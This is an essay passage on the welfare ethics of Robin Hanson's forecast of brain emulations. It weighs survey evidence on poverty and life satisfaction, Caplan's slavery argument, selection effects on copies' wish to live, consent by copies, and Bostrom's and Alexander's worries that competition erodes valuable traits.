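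Much of the spread comes from wording. Dupret and Plant note that people give higher numbers for a neutral state of wellbeing than for a life that is barely worth living. The answers of 1.26 and 5.30 both come from the same British pilot, the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*. Whether the alternative is dying or never existing seems to matter much less, since those two questions produced nearly the same answer. Uneven spacing on the scale is probably not the main problem either. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in new experiments that people treat the steps on such scales as only mildly unequal.

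Dupret and Plant also explain why a better survey may not settle where the neutral level lies. If wellbeing consists of feeling happy, the neutral level on a happiness scale is naturally 5, halfway between happy and unhappy. If it consists of a person's own judgement of their life, people may be entitled to set the level for themselves. The only people in the table who were living in severe poverty when they answered put the neutral level at 0.56, far below the average poor respondent's own level. That favours Hanson, but it rests on 70 people, and answers to a question about dying also reflect fear of death and duties to one's children.

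### How much people would give up to avoid poverty

A much larger survey supports the other side. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked about 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to imagine a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years, and a drug without side effects that would give them extra years. The share not interested in the drug at all was 8% when it was free, 27% when it cost half their household income for life, and 53% when it meant living permanently below their country's poverty line.

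Decerf and colleagues turn such answers into a measure by dividing the welfare a person loses by being poor for a year by the welfare they would lose by being dead for that year. For example, someone who chooses 15 years in poverty over 10 years at their present income values a poor year at more than two thirds of an ordinary one, so poverty takes away less than a third of a year's welfare. When asked what a person much like themselves would do, 69% of respondents expected that person to choose the 10 years. From the main questions, Decerf and colleagues put the loss between half and all of a year's welfare, with 75% as their middle value, which makes a year in poverty worth about a quarter of an ordinary year.

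The median answer was that a year in poverty loses 95% of its value, so the typical respondent saw almost nothing worth having in it. Even the small remaining value is partly a result of the method. Decerf and colleagues assumed that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead, so they could not have found a negative value.

However, most of these respondents were imagining poverty rather than living in it, and the country results suggest that this matters. In the first round of the survey, the median loss was 64% in Nigeria, where the poverty line was $950 per person a year, and 89% in the United States, where it was $16,800. Americans rated life at the poverty line as closer to worthless than Nigerians did, even though the American poverty line allows a far more comfortable life. They were presumably judging the fall from what they were used to, and perhaps the shame of being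 poor among people who are not.

IDinsight's more recent work, among poorer people, gives a different impression. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on pilots run in Kenya and India in 2025. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of cash transfers would make them choose the cash over saving one more child's life. They apparently did not think that a child born into poverty had little to live for, though many may have refused to compare a life with money, in which case their answers do not show how good they think such a life is.

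### How far this carries over to emulations

The comparison is unfair to emulations in one respect, because hunger, disease and infant deaths make up much of what is bad about poverty today, and Hanson's emulations would have none of these. The angry reader's objection is therefore stronger against Hanson's view of today's poor than against his forecast.

The ladder scores suggest that removing such harms might not be enough. In the IDinsight survey, having a health condition was associated with a score only 0.3 steps lower, so good health alone would move the average from 2.8 to about 3.1. At 0.4 steps per doubling, consumption would have to rise 45-fold to move the average from 2.8 to 5. Virtual palaces might be equivalent to a rise that large, or they might add very little if people judge their lives against their neighbours'. These are only correlations, and the respondents mostly described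 the steps of the ladder in terms of money and goods. IDinsight also did not measure mood, and people who are dissatisfied with their circumstances can still be in a good mood most of the day.

Emulations might also lack things that poor people have, and these are harder to measure. A poor farmer may have children and slack seasons, whereas Hanson expects child emulations to be rare and adult ones to work most of the time. The first emulations would also remember being rich. Hanson expects their originals to be well-paid people at the peak of their careers, who may feel the drop to a subsistence wage the way the American respondents imagined it. Their food and housing would not get worse, but they would lose most of their evenings. Later clans, scanned as children, would have less of a well-paid life to remember.

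### Pain as a motive

All of this assumes that emulations live in comfort because comfort is cheap. Caplan, on Econlib, asked why their owners would not threaten them with hunger, pain and sudden death to make them work harder, and occasionally carry out the threats to keep them credible. *The Age of Em* had suggested that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs, since employers today almost never use it. Caplan replied that free workers would quit, which slaves cannot do. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb, and they produced one quickly.

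In a second exchange on Econlib, Hanson replied that he had never ruled out slavery, but that most people in history had not been slaves, even when competition was strong. He said that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was not known for its productivity, and that research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical tasks. He thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody would expect them to do better under torture. Caplan said he would expect them to, if they were not free to quit. He also said that the research covers workers who can leave, and that the Soviet and Nazi camps existed more to crush enemies than to produce anything.

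Caplan's (2016) more original argument is that copying would let an owner find out what a slave can do. An owner who does not know this will set some quotas too high and punish people for nothing, which is wasteful. If he threatens to execute everybody below the 90th percentile of output, he has to kill 90% of his workers. He could instead make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieve, and hold every later copy to that standard. Caplan also expects most people, and therefore the law, not to regard emulations as human.

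In a comment on that post, Peter McCluskey doubted that owners could watch so closely. A human owner who checked on emulated workers once a day would see them about once every three or four of their years, which he compared to managing sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would have to leave daily control to emulated managers, whom McCluskey expects to sympathize with their staff as human managers do.

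In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that full control over slaves, enforced with pain, was common in galleys, mines and cotton fields. Where a job needed judgment or gave slaves chances for sabotage, owners more often allowed them some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. In southern American cities, many owners just collected a fixed payment or a share of the slave's income. Hanson expects emulated work to be mostly complex, so he thinks holding a worker's debt would serve an investor about as well as owning the worker. He accepts that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill all of those jobs.

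Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected this to at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also pointed to well-developed credit markets for buying slaves, which weakens Hanson's suggestion that a lack of credit may have led owners to keep slaves instead of converting them into debtors. That leaves Hanson's other explanation, that force was especially productive on plantations. The correction does not affect Hanson's claim that most people in history were free, but it shows that a competitive economy can run on slavery for a long time where the work suits it.

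### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson's strongest point is that low wages leave little for a slave owner to take. In the working-hours example, a free emulation earning 2 units an hour works 12 hours a day and spends the other 12 as it likes. An owner could make it work 16 hours, collect 32 units, pay 24 to run it and keep 8. If losses from resentment, monitoring and sabotage equal a quarter of the output, the profit is gone. When an hour of work sells for 1.6 units, the owner keeps only 1.6 units a day, which a loss of little more than 6% of output would wipe out, and at 1.5 units an hour the owner keeps nothing.

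This is less comforting than it sounds, because slavery stops paying only because free workers by then work nearly as many hours as slaves. When margins are thin, a small rise in output can also make slavery much more profitable. If fear raised output by 10% when an hour sells for 1.6 units, the owner's profit would more than double, from 1.6 to about 4.2 units a day. One reader of Hanson's post noted that an owner could also save on punishment by training one emulation under harsh conditions and then copying it, which spreads the cost over all the copies.

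The dispute is therefore about whether fear makes people better or worse at complicated work that they cannot leave, and both sides offered thin evidence. Caplan cited one vivid case, in which the scientists may have had other reasons to work hard. Hanson cited a large body of research, but none of it was on skilled workers whom an employer could legally torture. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson made a narrower and stronger argument. The first scans would destroy the brain, so unless somebody killed people to scan them, the first emulations would be volunteers who did not expect to become slaves.

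Those who share Caplan's fear have a reason to want emulations to own themselves by law. A copy limit would not give them that protection, because each of ten enslaved copies could suffer as badly as each of a million. Caplan was not asking for either rule. He thinks that emulations would not be conscious and that his scenario would therefore make biological people fabulously rich without harming anyone. Another reader, Jan Mikkelsen, objected that it seems reasonable to treat a mind as conscious if it works harder to avoid pain.

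### Copying the most docile

Caplan also objects that employers would choose whom to copy, and could choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and never complain. If they did, Hanson's picture of emulations as recognisably human, with friendships and ambitions, would be mostly wrong.

Hanson looked for evidence that employers or slave owners had valued docility and found little. Psychologists group docility with submissiveness and dependence, traits associated mainly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs today. Buyers of slaves in the American South paid more for men, for artisan skills and for a guarantee that the slave would not run away. However, paying for that guarantee comes fairly close to paying for docility, and an employer choosing from a whole population could look for someone both docile and calm.

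Docile workers need not be miserable. People who love their work and want little else would suffer least from a 16-hour day, and one of Caplan's readers suggested copying people who enjoy servitude. Such a workforce might be happier than the one Hanson describes, but it would also be less likely to object if its owners treated it badly, so the two objections are more serious together than separately.

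### Whether the most efficient work would be enjoyable

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether work done as efficiently as possible would be fun. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he does not think the answer is obvious. Employers would probably select people who like working, and emulations would not have some of today's causes of unhappiness, such as injury. How people feel about their work today is some guide, but a poor one if both the jobs and the workers change.

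Whether copies would be happy may depend on whether happiness makes them more productive. If good moods evolved because they helped people act well, and they still help people work harder, employers would have a reason to keep their workers happy. If good moods are a distraction, or if steady, flat concentration works just as well, the market would give employers no reason to choose a cheerful copy over a wretched one that produces the same amount.

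Hanson can answer that productivity and contentment tend to go together in actual people, since anxious and unhappy workers usually produce less. That is a reason to expect the first clans to be fairly contented, but a weaker reason to expect the same of their distant copies, because employers would keep selecting for output rather than contentment.

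## Whether wanting to live shows that a life is good

Defenders of free copying can let the copies judge whether such lives are good. On his page for *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em" ("em" is short for "emulation"). If copies would rather live than not, a rule that prevents their existence does not seem to benefit them. But "wanting to live" can mean several things, and employers would choose whom to copy partly by who wants to live.

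### Three tests

A life might be judged good because the person prefers to go on living, because she is glad that she has existed, or because it contains more good experience than bad, whatever she thinks of it. Most lives that pass one of these tests probably pass all three, but some do not.

| Life | Prefers to go on | Glad to have existed | More good experience than bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventy happy years, then a painful last illness | No | Yes | Yes |
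| An aid worker who is wretched most days but thinks the work matters | Yes | Yes | No |
| A parent who wishes she had never been born but stays for her children | Yes | No | No |

Real people give similar answers. A translator who joined a 2012 online discussion of Hanson's forecast could not tell whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad, and saw no reason for anyone to make a second person to live the same life. The translator still did not want to die, partly because of a husband, a cat and a coming holiday, and partly because dying is probably unpleasant. Another participant knew several people who do not think their own lives are worth living but stay alive to improve the world.

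Fear, duty and habit can keep someone in a bad life, so wanting to live is weak evidence that an ordinary person's life is good. It would in some ways be better evidence about emulations, because an emulation could stop without pain and leave another copy to look after her family. Hanson also expects emulations to watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs, which would give them a good idea of the life ahead. If an emulation knows what is coming and could leave painlessly but stays, she probably finds her life worth having.

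Being glad to have existed is weaker evidence of a good life for copies than for other people, because a copy also remembers the years its original lived. Suppose an original lives 40 years, each 2 points above the neutral level, and her copy then lives five years, each 3 points below it. The copy looks back on 80 good points and 15 bad ones and is glad to have existed. But the 40 good years would have happened without her, so making her added only the 15 bad points. Her gladness should count only if her life since the copying is worth living, and a mind that remembers a happy childhood may find that hard to judge separately.

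### Better lives or more lives

In July 2012 the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that competition would cause mass death among uploads who love life but are unhappy. Minds that do not want to live drop out of the market, so those that remain want to live, but they need not be happy. Because they earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, a small fall in pay is enough to kill one.

Hanson replied that most people in history were poor and that most animals live hard, short lives. He asked whether Armstrong thought those lives were not worth living and would prefer that they had never existed. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must regard people like himself as rare exceptions, and might wonder whether his own existence justified all the suffering of his ancestors. Armstrong answered that he would prefer those lives to have been better, rather than more numerous.

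Armstrong's answer is consistent, but it leaves Hanson's question open. Someone can think that a medieval peasant's life was worth living and still prefer fewer, better lives. Another participant argued that a moral theory has to guide choices about the future but need not evaluate the past, which nobody can change. That does not help much, because Hanson was using the past as evidence. If emulations would live about as well as the average ancestor, a judgment about the ancestors' lives also applies to the lives of emulations.

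Hanson also suggested that Armstrong wanted above all to slow change enough that people very much like him would stay in charge. Armstrong denied this and said he would eagerly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics, white people, himself or any copy of himself if that avoided the Malthusian outcome. He wanted change towards more excitement, freedom and fun, and objected only to worlds with little individual choice, a lot of death and possibly a lot of pain.

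When another participant pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he said it would add trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. He assumed that the emulations' lives would be worth living, which Armstrong doubted, and that adding more such lives is a gain, which is a question for population ethics. Hanson is less sure in a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, where he says of readers who study the details and still want to disown such descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

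### Why nearly every copy would agree

Suppose an observer thinks an emulation's life is equally likely to be decent or miserable. Of every 1,000 candidates, 900 would agree to live the life if it is decent, but only one would if it is miserable. If the observer asks one candidate at random and she agrees, the odds that the life is decent rise from even to 900 to 1, so her answer is strong evidence.

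If employers copy only candidates who agree, then in the miserable case they make a million copies of the one who agreed and none of the 999 who refused. An observer picks an emulation at random and asks whether she wants this life. She says yes, but she would also have said yes in the decent case, so the odds between the two cases stay even. The refusals are evidence for the miserable case, but an observer who meets only working emulations never learns of them.

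In 1994, Hanson predicted that most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short", because copying would again make evolution a powerful force on human values. If he is right, an outsider cannot tell whether an upload's life is good by asking whether the upload values it.

Selection and adaptation both weaken the evidence, but in different ways. A preference is adaptive if a person has come to want what she has because she cannot get anything better. A prisoner who turns down parole after thirty years may be an example. Adaptation changes what a mind wants, whereas selection changes which minds exist. Even if a copy is sincere, well informed and consistent all her life, her wish to live is only weak evidence of whether most people could bear to live as she does.

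Employers might also alter minds directly. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* expected that in a low-wage world, some people facing starvation would agree to extensive experiments on their minds in exchange for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain. An employer could benefit from a change that strengthened the will to live without improving anyone's mood. One critic of Hanson recalled reading that experimenters can make mice want brain stimulation that hurts them, which suggests that it is possible to want something without enjoying it.

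Emulations may not answer honestly when asked whether they want to live. Hanson expects them to agree to occasional tests inside simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and to be especially loyal in any unusual situation because it might be such a test. If a stranger asked a worker whether she would rather be dead, she might suspect a test and give the loyal answer instead of the honest one.

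One good reply from defenders is that the same doubt applies to biological people. Natural selection gave nearly every animal a strong aversion to death, whether or not its life was pleasant, so if selection discredits an emulation's wish to live as evidence of a good life, it discredits ours too. That is true of the wish to live taken alone. People have other evidence about their own lives, such as how they feel on an ordinary afternoon, but so would emulations. An observer who could see their moods would not need to rely on their wish to live.

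The other reply is that the rare person who accepts a hard life may really enjoy it. Suppose two candidates would accept a job at 1.6 units an hour. One loves the work and needs little time off, and the other is miserable but terrified of ending. If only one of them will take 1.55, her copies fill every post. Enjoying the work is one reason to accept low pay, but so are fear, a sense of duty and indifference to one's own comfort. An employer who looks only at the price has no reason to care why a candidate accepts less.

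Selection distorts the evidence less if more people would accept low-wage copying to begin with. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* argued that employers need very little selection if large fractions of people are willing to make copies that earn low wages. If so, the invented figure of one in 1,000 is far too low.

### How many would choose a longer, poorer life

The best available evidence on this is a survey in which Decerf and colleagues asked people whether they would take a life-extending drug if it meant living in poverty, because they asked broad samples of people, not only those who had already agreed. The polling company YouGov ran the survey online in 2024 and 2025, with at least 2,000 people in each country, and the Melbourne Institute published it as a working paper in 2026. Each person answered three such questions, and Decerf and colleagues randomly varied both the time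 left without the drug and the years it added.

When the drug extended remaining life by half, for example from 10 years to 15, 13% to 40% of respondents accepted poverty to get it, depending on the country. When it tripled remaining life, 23% to 53% did. Far more took the drug when it cost half their household income, and 39% to 78% took it for the smaller gain.

Many people refused decades of extra life if it meant living in poverty. Some respondents in the 2025 round had to choose between 4 years at their present income and 44 in poverty, and the median result from that round implies that fewer than half would take the 44. Decerf and colleagues asked respondents which of two whole lives most people in their country would choose, and 67% picked dying at 50 without ever having been poor over dying at 75 after a life of poverty.

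These refusals do not show that respondents thought a poor life worse than no life. If an ordinary year is worth 1, someone who turns down 44 poor years for 4 ordinary ones must value a poor year at less than one eleventh, which can still be above zero. Testing whether they thought poverty worse than nothing would require a choice between poverty and immediate death, but every respondent could choose at least four ordinary years instead. Decerf and colleagues did ask some people whether life at the lower standard would be worth living. They counted those who said no, and who never took the drug on those terms, as losing the whole value of the year.

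Respondents seem to have understood the questions. Decerf and colleagues showed about a third of the people in the first round photographs of how poor households in their country live, and their answers hardly differed from everyone else's. People were more likely to accept poverty if they were positive about life, had children or expected to live long, and less likely if they were older or richer. Many of those who said they would not live on half their income wrote that it would not be enough, or that it would hurt their families. Worry about family may not apply to a copy, because the drug made the whole household poor, and a copy starting from scratch may have no household to support.

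If 13% to 40% of ordinary people would accept poverty for a moderately longer life, employers choosing among 1,000 volunteers would find 130 to 400 willing ones. Selection would then raise the acceptance rate by a factor of two and a half to eight, rather than a thousand. That supports the commenter's view that willing people would be common, and makes it less likely that the copies would be abnormal people who tolerate what nobody else could bear. But more than half the public in every country surveyed would still refuse a bargain that nearly every emulation had accepted.

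The survey asks about extending one's own life, though, not about being copied. The patient who takes the drug gives up her own income and lives in poverty herself, whereas an original who agrees to copying keeps her income and someone else, the copy, is poor. More people would probably agree to copying, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the copy's life is good.

### Whether the original's consent binds the copy

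Unlike a child, a copy remembers agreeing to be created. On one view this settles the matter, because she is only keeping a promise she remembers making. The argument is stronger if she could have refused, and Hanson expects emulations who can veto copies to feel more ownership of their existence.

But the original may have agreed on behalf of a copy she did not care about. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18* expected that one could find people who would consent to being copied with few or no assurances about what would happen to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who do not regard a copy as themselves, and the commenter thought that many such people already exist.

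Suppose an employer offers an original a fee worth 10 points to her for the right to make nine copies, each of whom will have a life worth minus 4. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as any of the ten, she expects one tenth of 10 minus nine tenths of 4, or minus 2.6, and refuses. If she is certain that she will wake up as the original, she expects 10 and signs. Each of the nine copies then remembers signing and being certain that she would wake up as the original.

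Caring about copies can also lead people to refuse good lives. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* describes a wish for the largest possible proportion of future selves to be happy, but not for more of them. Someone with this view whose own life is worth 8 would turn down nine copies at 2, because the average would fall to 2.6, even though each copy's life would be worth living. Employers would end up with copies of people who do not mind the average falling or do not care about their copies at all.

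A promise made under such terms seems weak. Courts generally will not enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, even though the person who signs is also the one who suffers. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* raised the harder case of an original who arranges in advance for one copy to suffer abuse and the other to benefit. If the abused copy can appeal to the law, the arrangement is not binding, and if she cannot, originals can sign away their copies' legal protection against abuse. Another participant had little sympathy for her, arguing that a copy who complains of oppression by her near-identical twin all but admits that she would have done the same. That may be a fair judgment of her as a moral agent, but it does not make her life any better.

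As one remedy, the participants discussed a right to leave. Copies who had grown sufficiently different from their clan could apply for independence, under a yearly quota tied to economic growth. Applicants above the quota would wait inside the clan, or in a suspended state, until a place opened. Clans could make as many copies as they could afford, but the quota would still limit how many of them could become free people, making it a milder form of copy limit.

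Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation, Emma, who starts as an average of brain scans that a company took from thousands of volunteers for this purpose. The volunteers agreed to be scanned, but Emma is not a continuation of any one of them and does not remember agreeing, so nobody could have consented to becoming her. An argument from remembered consent therefore covers only copies of one particular person.

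### The end of a short-lived copy

If wanting to live shows that a life is good, ending a copy who wants to live seems to take something good from her. Most copies in Hanson's scenario are short-lived, so an enormous number of them would be ended.

In his recorded talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares a short-lived copy to someone who knows at the start of a party that she will not remember it. She could tell herself that she is about to die, or that she just won't remember what she did. Likewise, a copy could think of herself as a creature with a short life and hate it, or as part of a larger person who will not remember this part. Hanson expects emulations to take the more relaxed view because it helps them get along. Even if that view would be useful to them, it could still be mistaken.

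Some theories of personal identity support this attitude. *My attitude towards death* discusses the view that a person survives if some future person, who might be a copy, is sufficiently similar to them. On this view, a copy who ends after an hour loses very little, because a nearly identical person goes on. IEET's *Paradiso and Inferno in Robin Hanson's 'The Age of EM'*, a review on a technology-ethics site, recommends the attitude to people today, because they need not fear a "local" death as much if other copies will remain.

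The comparison with forgetting is strongest for a copy who ends after an hour and gets weaker the longer a copy lives. A worker who split from her original twenty years ago has friends, skills and memories that nobody else has, and no one would describe her end as forgetting an evening. If a whole clan becomes uncompetitive, there may be no working copy left who could be said to have forgotten anything. A contributor to *How safe are uploads* expected "massive" annihilation of uploads as soon as they became slightly obsolete, and compared a recession in their economy to a bad harvest among subsistence farmers. If a million copies earn exactly their running costs and clients cut their spending by 10%, either 100,000 copies stop running or all of them run a tenth slower.

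Hanson replied to Armstrong that almost any competitive scenario has a lot of "death" in a broad enough sense of the word, but that this hardly implies that individuals would often feel terror, which depends on framing and psychology. This is a good answer to the fear that copies would live in dread. It does not address the view that death is bad mainly because of the life it cuts off, since a person who dies calmly in her sleep loses as many years as one who dies afraid.

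Forgetting also hides what most of the life was like. In his talk, Hanson imagines an emulation who makes a thousand copies every day, only one of whom goes on to the next day. She would remember a life of leisure although she had been working well over 99% of the time. If each of the thousand works eight hours and she has sixteen hours off, together they live 8,000 hours of work and 16 of leisure. If an hour of leisure is worth 3 points, the day comes to 848 points when an hour of work is worth 0.1, and to minus 752 when it is worth minus 0.1. Either way, she remembers only the leisure, worth 48 points, and would sincerely say that she was glad to be alive.

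Consent matters to whether an ending wrongs the copy, as well as to whether it harms her. Bradley and Saad describe a company that regularly erases Emma's memory, even when she behaves well, so that she cannot plan against it, and they count wrongful destruction among the wrongs that such a company could easily commit. Emma never agreed to the erasures, whereas Hanson's worker chose in the morning to make a copy who would end by night. An intermediate case is a copy who agreed in the morning and changes her mind at noon. If her wish to live is good evidence in the morning that her life is worth having, it is hard to see why it should count for nothing at noon.

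One way to respect her change of mind is to retire her at a very slow speed instead of ending her. Even a copy made to run for an hour could afford this if wages stayed a little above running costs. At a millionth of human speed and 5% interest, a fund of 0.18 units would keep her running indefinitely, and an hour's work paid at 2 units leaves her 1 unit after running costs. But her next hour of experience would take 114 years. Hanson roughly guesses that the whole age of emulations might last a year or two of outside time, in which she would experience about one more minute.

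## Whether worthwhile lives would survive continued competition

Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience one or two thousand years in a year or two of outside time, long enough for a clan to copy, retrain and alter itself many times. The lives that Hanson defends belong mostly to the first emulations, who would still be recognisable people with friends, jokes and a need for rest. If those things take up working time, employers have a reason to prefer copies with slightly less of them, and the reductions could accumulate because each round of copying starts from the previous one. So even if defenders of free copying are right that the first emulations would have worthwhile lives, they could be wrong about nearly all the later ones.

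### What selection might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) disputes what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and rising living standards. He argues that this past progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, every observer would still live on one of the others and see a record of steady success. Even if evolution was bound to produce creatures like us, it may not continue in a direction we would want.

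He then describes two futures in which life grows ever more complex while everything worth having disappears. In the one he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate individual abilities from emulated minds and combine them with abilities from other minds. An emulation who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module. She rents another to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life. Emulations who prefer to do these things themselves earn less than those who rent. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and minds gradually break up into interchangeable modules.

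Consciousness could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Bostrom points out that companies and states are already very complex, and that hardly anyone thinks they have feelings beyond those of the people in them. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a diseased piece of brain does not wrong the piece. An economy could consist entirely of such things, some of them far cleverer than any person, and contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom returned to this possibility ten years later in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, comparing such a society to a Disneyland without children.

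In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing but work. Humour, games, music, love and parenthood helped our ancestors or did them little harm, but Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that they will remain advantageous. The fittest life might be endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom does not say that either future is likely. He grants that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, perhaps because a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. He doubts this because human minds suit the limits of biological brains. Once engineers can duplicate parts at will and join them with fast connections, the best design may be very different.

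He also asks whether play might survive as a form of advertising. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit and dancing may have started similarly. But much of this display serves to attract mates, whom a copy does not need, and some of it is worthless in itself, as when chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed much of their own wealth to impress rivals. An emulation could also prove its qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect it, much as lenders look at bank statements rather than wristwatches. This seems the strongest objection to the idea that play would survive among emulations, since a mind stored as a file is much easier to inspect than a person.

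### How quickly a small handicap adds up

Suppose half of all emulations belong to clans that keep up their music, and music slows growth slightly, so that these clans multiply by 1.98 each time the other clans double. The ratio of musical to unmusical emulations then falls by 1% with each doubling. After 24 doublings the ratio is 0.79 (0.99^24), so musical emulations make up 44% of the population. After 500 doublings they make up less than 1%.

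| Growth lost per doubling | Share after 24 doublings | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 48% | 38% |
| 1% | 44% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 23% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 10% | 7% | 0.003% | almost none |

The number of doublings in Hanson's year or two depends on how fast the economy grows. *Book Review* (2016), a long discussion of *The Age of Em* by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's estimate that the emulation economy might double every year, month, week or day. If it doubles monthly, two years allow only 24 doublings, and a 1% handicap hardly matters. If it doubles daily, 500 doublings take about 16 months, and the same handicap nearly eliminates the trait before the era ends.

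However, no population can double 500 times, because it would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growing from a thousand emulations to a trillion takes 30 doublings, after which the musical clans would still make up about 42% of the population. Rapid growth therefore weeds out traits less than it first seems to.

Selection could continue after growth stopped, though, because new copies would replace old ones on the same hardware. If employers reconsidered whom to copy once per working day, and the musical clans lost 1% each time, 500 rounds would take 500 subjective days, or half a day of outside time at a thousand times human speed. This is close to a worst case, since employers would probably not compare all their workers so often or so accurately. Still, the shortness of the era gives little protection by itself.

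Low wages can also turn a small handicap into a large one. If pay has fallen to the running cost of the leanest competitor, a copy whose love of music makes her mind cost 1% more to run loses money every hour. Savings equal to one year's running costs would cover those losses for a hundred years. But if she stops work for a third of the day while her rivals never stop, the same savings run out in three years.

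Bostrom notes that an "outcompeted" type may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of the whole. In the example, the musical clans grow about 13 million-fold during the 24 doublings in which their share falls from 50% to 44%. Bostrom thinks even this kind of survival would be a disaster if the share kept falling, because the other types would use up space and matter that could have supported better lives. But he accepts that minds with no value in themselves, such as robots without feelings, could be a benefit if they enlarged the economy. For example, people would be richer with 44% of an economy than with all of one a third its size.

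### Tweaked minds

Alexander's main objection to *The Age of Em* is that its society would be an early stage of something worse. He describes a company making batteries for electric cars that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. Eventually its shareholders are banks run by software and its customers are other automated companies, whose trucks carry raw materials to still more factories. This economy could dig mines, build railways and settle other planets without anyone benefiting. Alexander calls it the Ascended Economy, and takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who welcomes it.

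Alexander places emulations partway along this road and thinks deliberate changes to their minds would take them most of the rest of the way. Hanson himself suggests that emulations might accept tweaks that suppress sexual desire, perhaps reversibly. Alexander adds stimulants, which could not harm a body and could act only on the parts of the brain that control attention. If an emulated lawyer began daydreaming about philosophy, her employer could raise her dose instead of firing her. Alexander also imagines employers controlling the reward centres of their workers' brains. Research on such changes would be quick, because experimenters could test them on thousands of identical copies and restore any they damaged.

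Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and one with no people in it. He concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who really enjoy working eighteen hours a day. He asks whether people may defend values because they are their own, even if they know those values are "provincial and arbitrary."

Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander seems to find value only in leisure and to be unable to see people absorbed in their work as fully human. He points out that Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long, careful essays, so he must have little leisure himself. Hanson calls him exactly the sort of person an emulation economy would want to copy almost unchanged, and doubts that drugs to stop his mind wandering would make him much more productive.

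A more general argument is that many of the things we value are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who build relationships with colleagues often do better than those who only finish their tasks, and love and sex help people form lasting bonds. Evolution kept these habits because they made our ancestors more competitive, so Hanson expects employers to try repairing and reusing them before discarding them.

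He limits the claim to the early emulation era and offers no long-term assurances. One reader replied that a slight improvement to a single emulation would let its copies take over an industry, because no company would turn down a worker who did the same job with 10% less processing power. Researchers who licensed the improvement for 5% of the copies' wages would collect that share of the industry's pay until someone did better, so many people would look for such improvements.

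This reply is strong because paid researchers could find in months improvements that blind selection would need hundreds of rounds of copying to spread. But it does not show that the improvements would remove anything valuable. The easiest 10% to cut from an emulation might be the circuits that control breathing and digestion, which a mind without a body would not need. Whether later cuts would reduce friendship or curiosity depends on how closely those are tied to good work, and neither Hanson nor Alexander has evidence about that.

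### Letting descendants differ

Hanson also argues that a change in our descendants' values need not be a loss. He imagines people who text so much that they stop talking aloud and then lose interest in music, though they still enjoy other arts, and he does not find this terrible. He complains that people who fear such changes seldom say what they want to keep fixed, whether today's songs, art in general or only the enjoyment of something. If competition continues, he expects our descendants to come to value reproduction directly and in the abstract, after which their values need not change again.

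He also points to the past, as he did against Armstrong. Competition has shaped animals with brains for at least half a billion years and, he judges, has given them lives that were worth living on average. Bostrom's argument about planets weakens this evidence, because anyone who looks back on evolution must be conscious, and so will find that consciousness has survived so far. Earlier creatures also couldn't rent a module to do arithmetic for them. Bostrom adds that human tastes are not adapted to present conditions, since a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and few men want to. If music and long holidays survive today partly because selection has not caught up with us, their survival is weak evidence that they would last once it has.

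In *The Age of Em*, Hanson advises readers who want to prevent the emulation era to first see it as its typical residents would, learning what emulations enjoy, take pride in and would criticise about us. He regards emulations as our descendants, and thinks a parent should get to know a child before disowning it. He notes that emulations may differ from us about as much as we differ from farmers, or farmers from foragers. Alexander agrees that our ancestors would be horrified by us. But he distrusts people who approve of all future values in advance, since they usually have in mind values slightly more progressive than their own. He credits Hanson with describing a future likely to upset even them.

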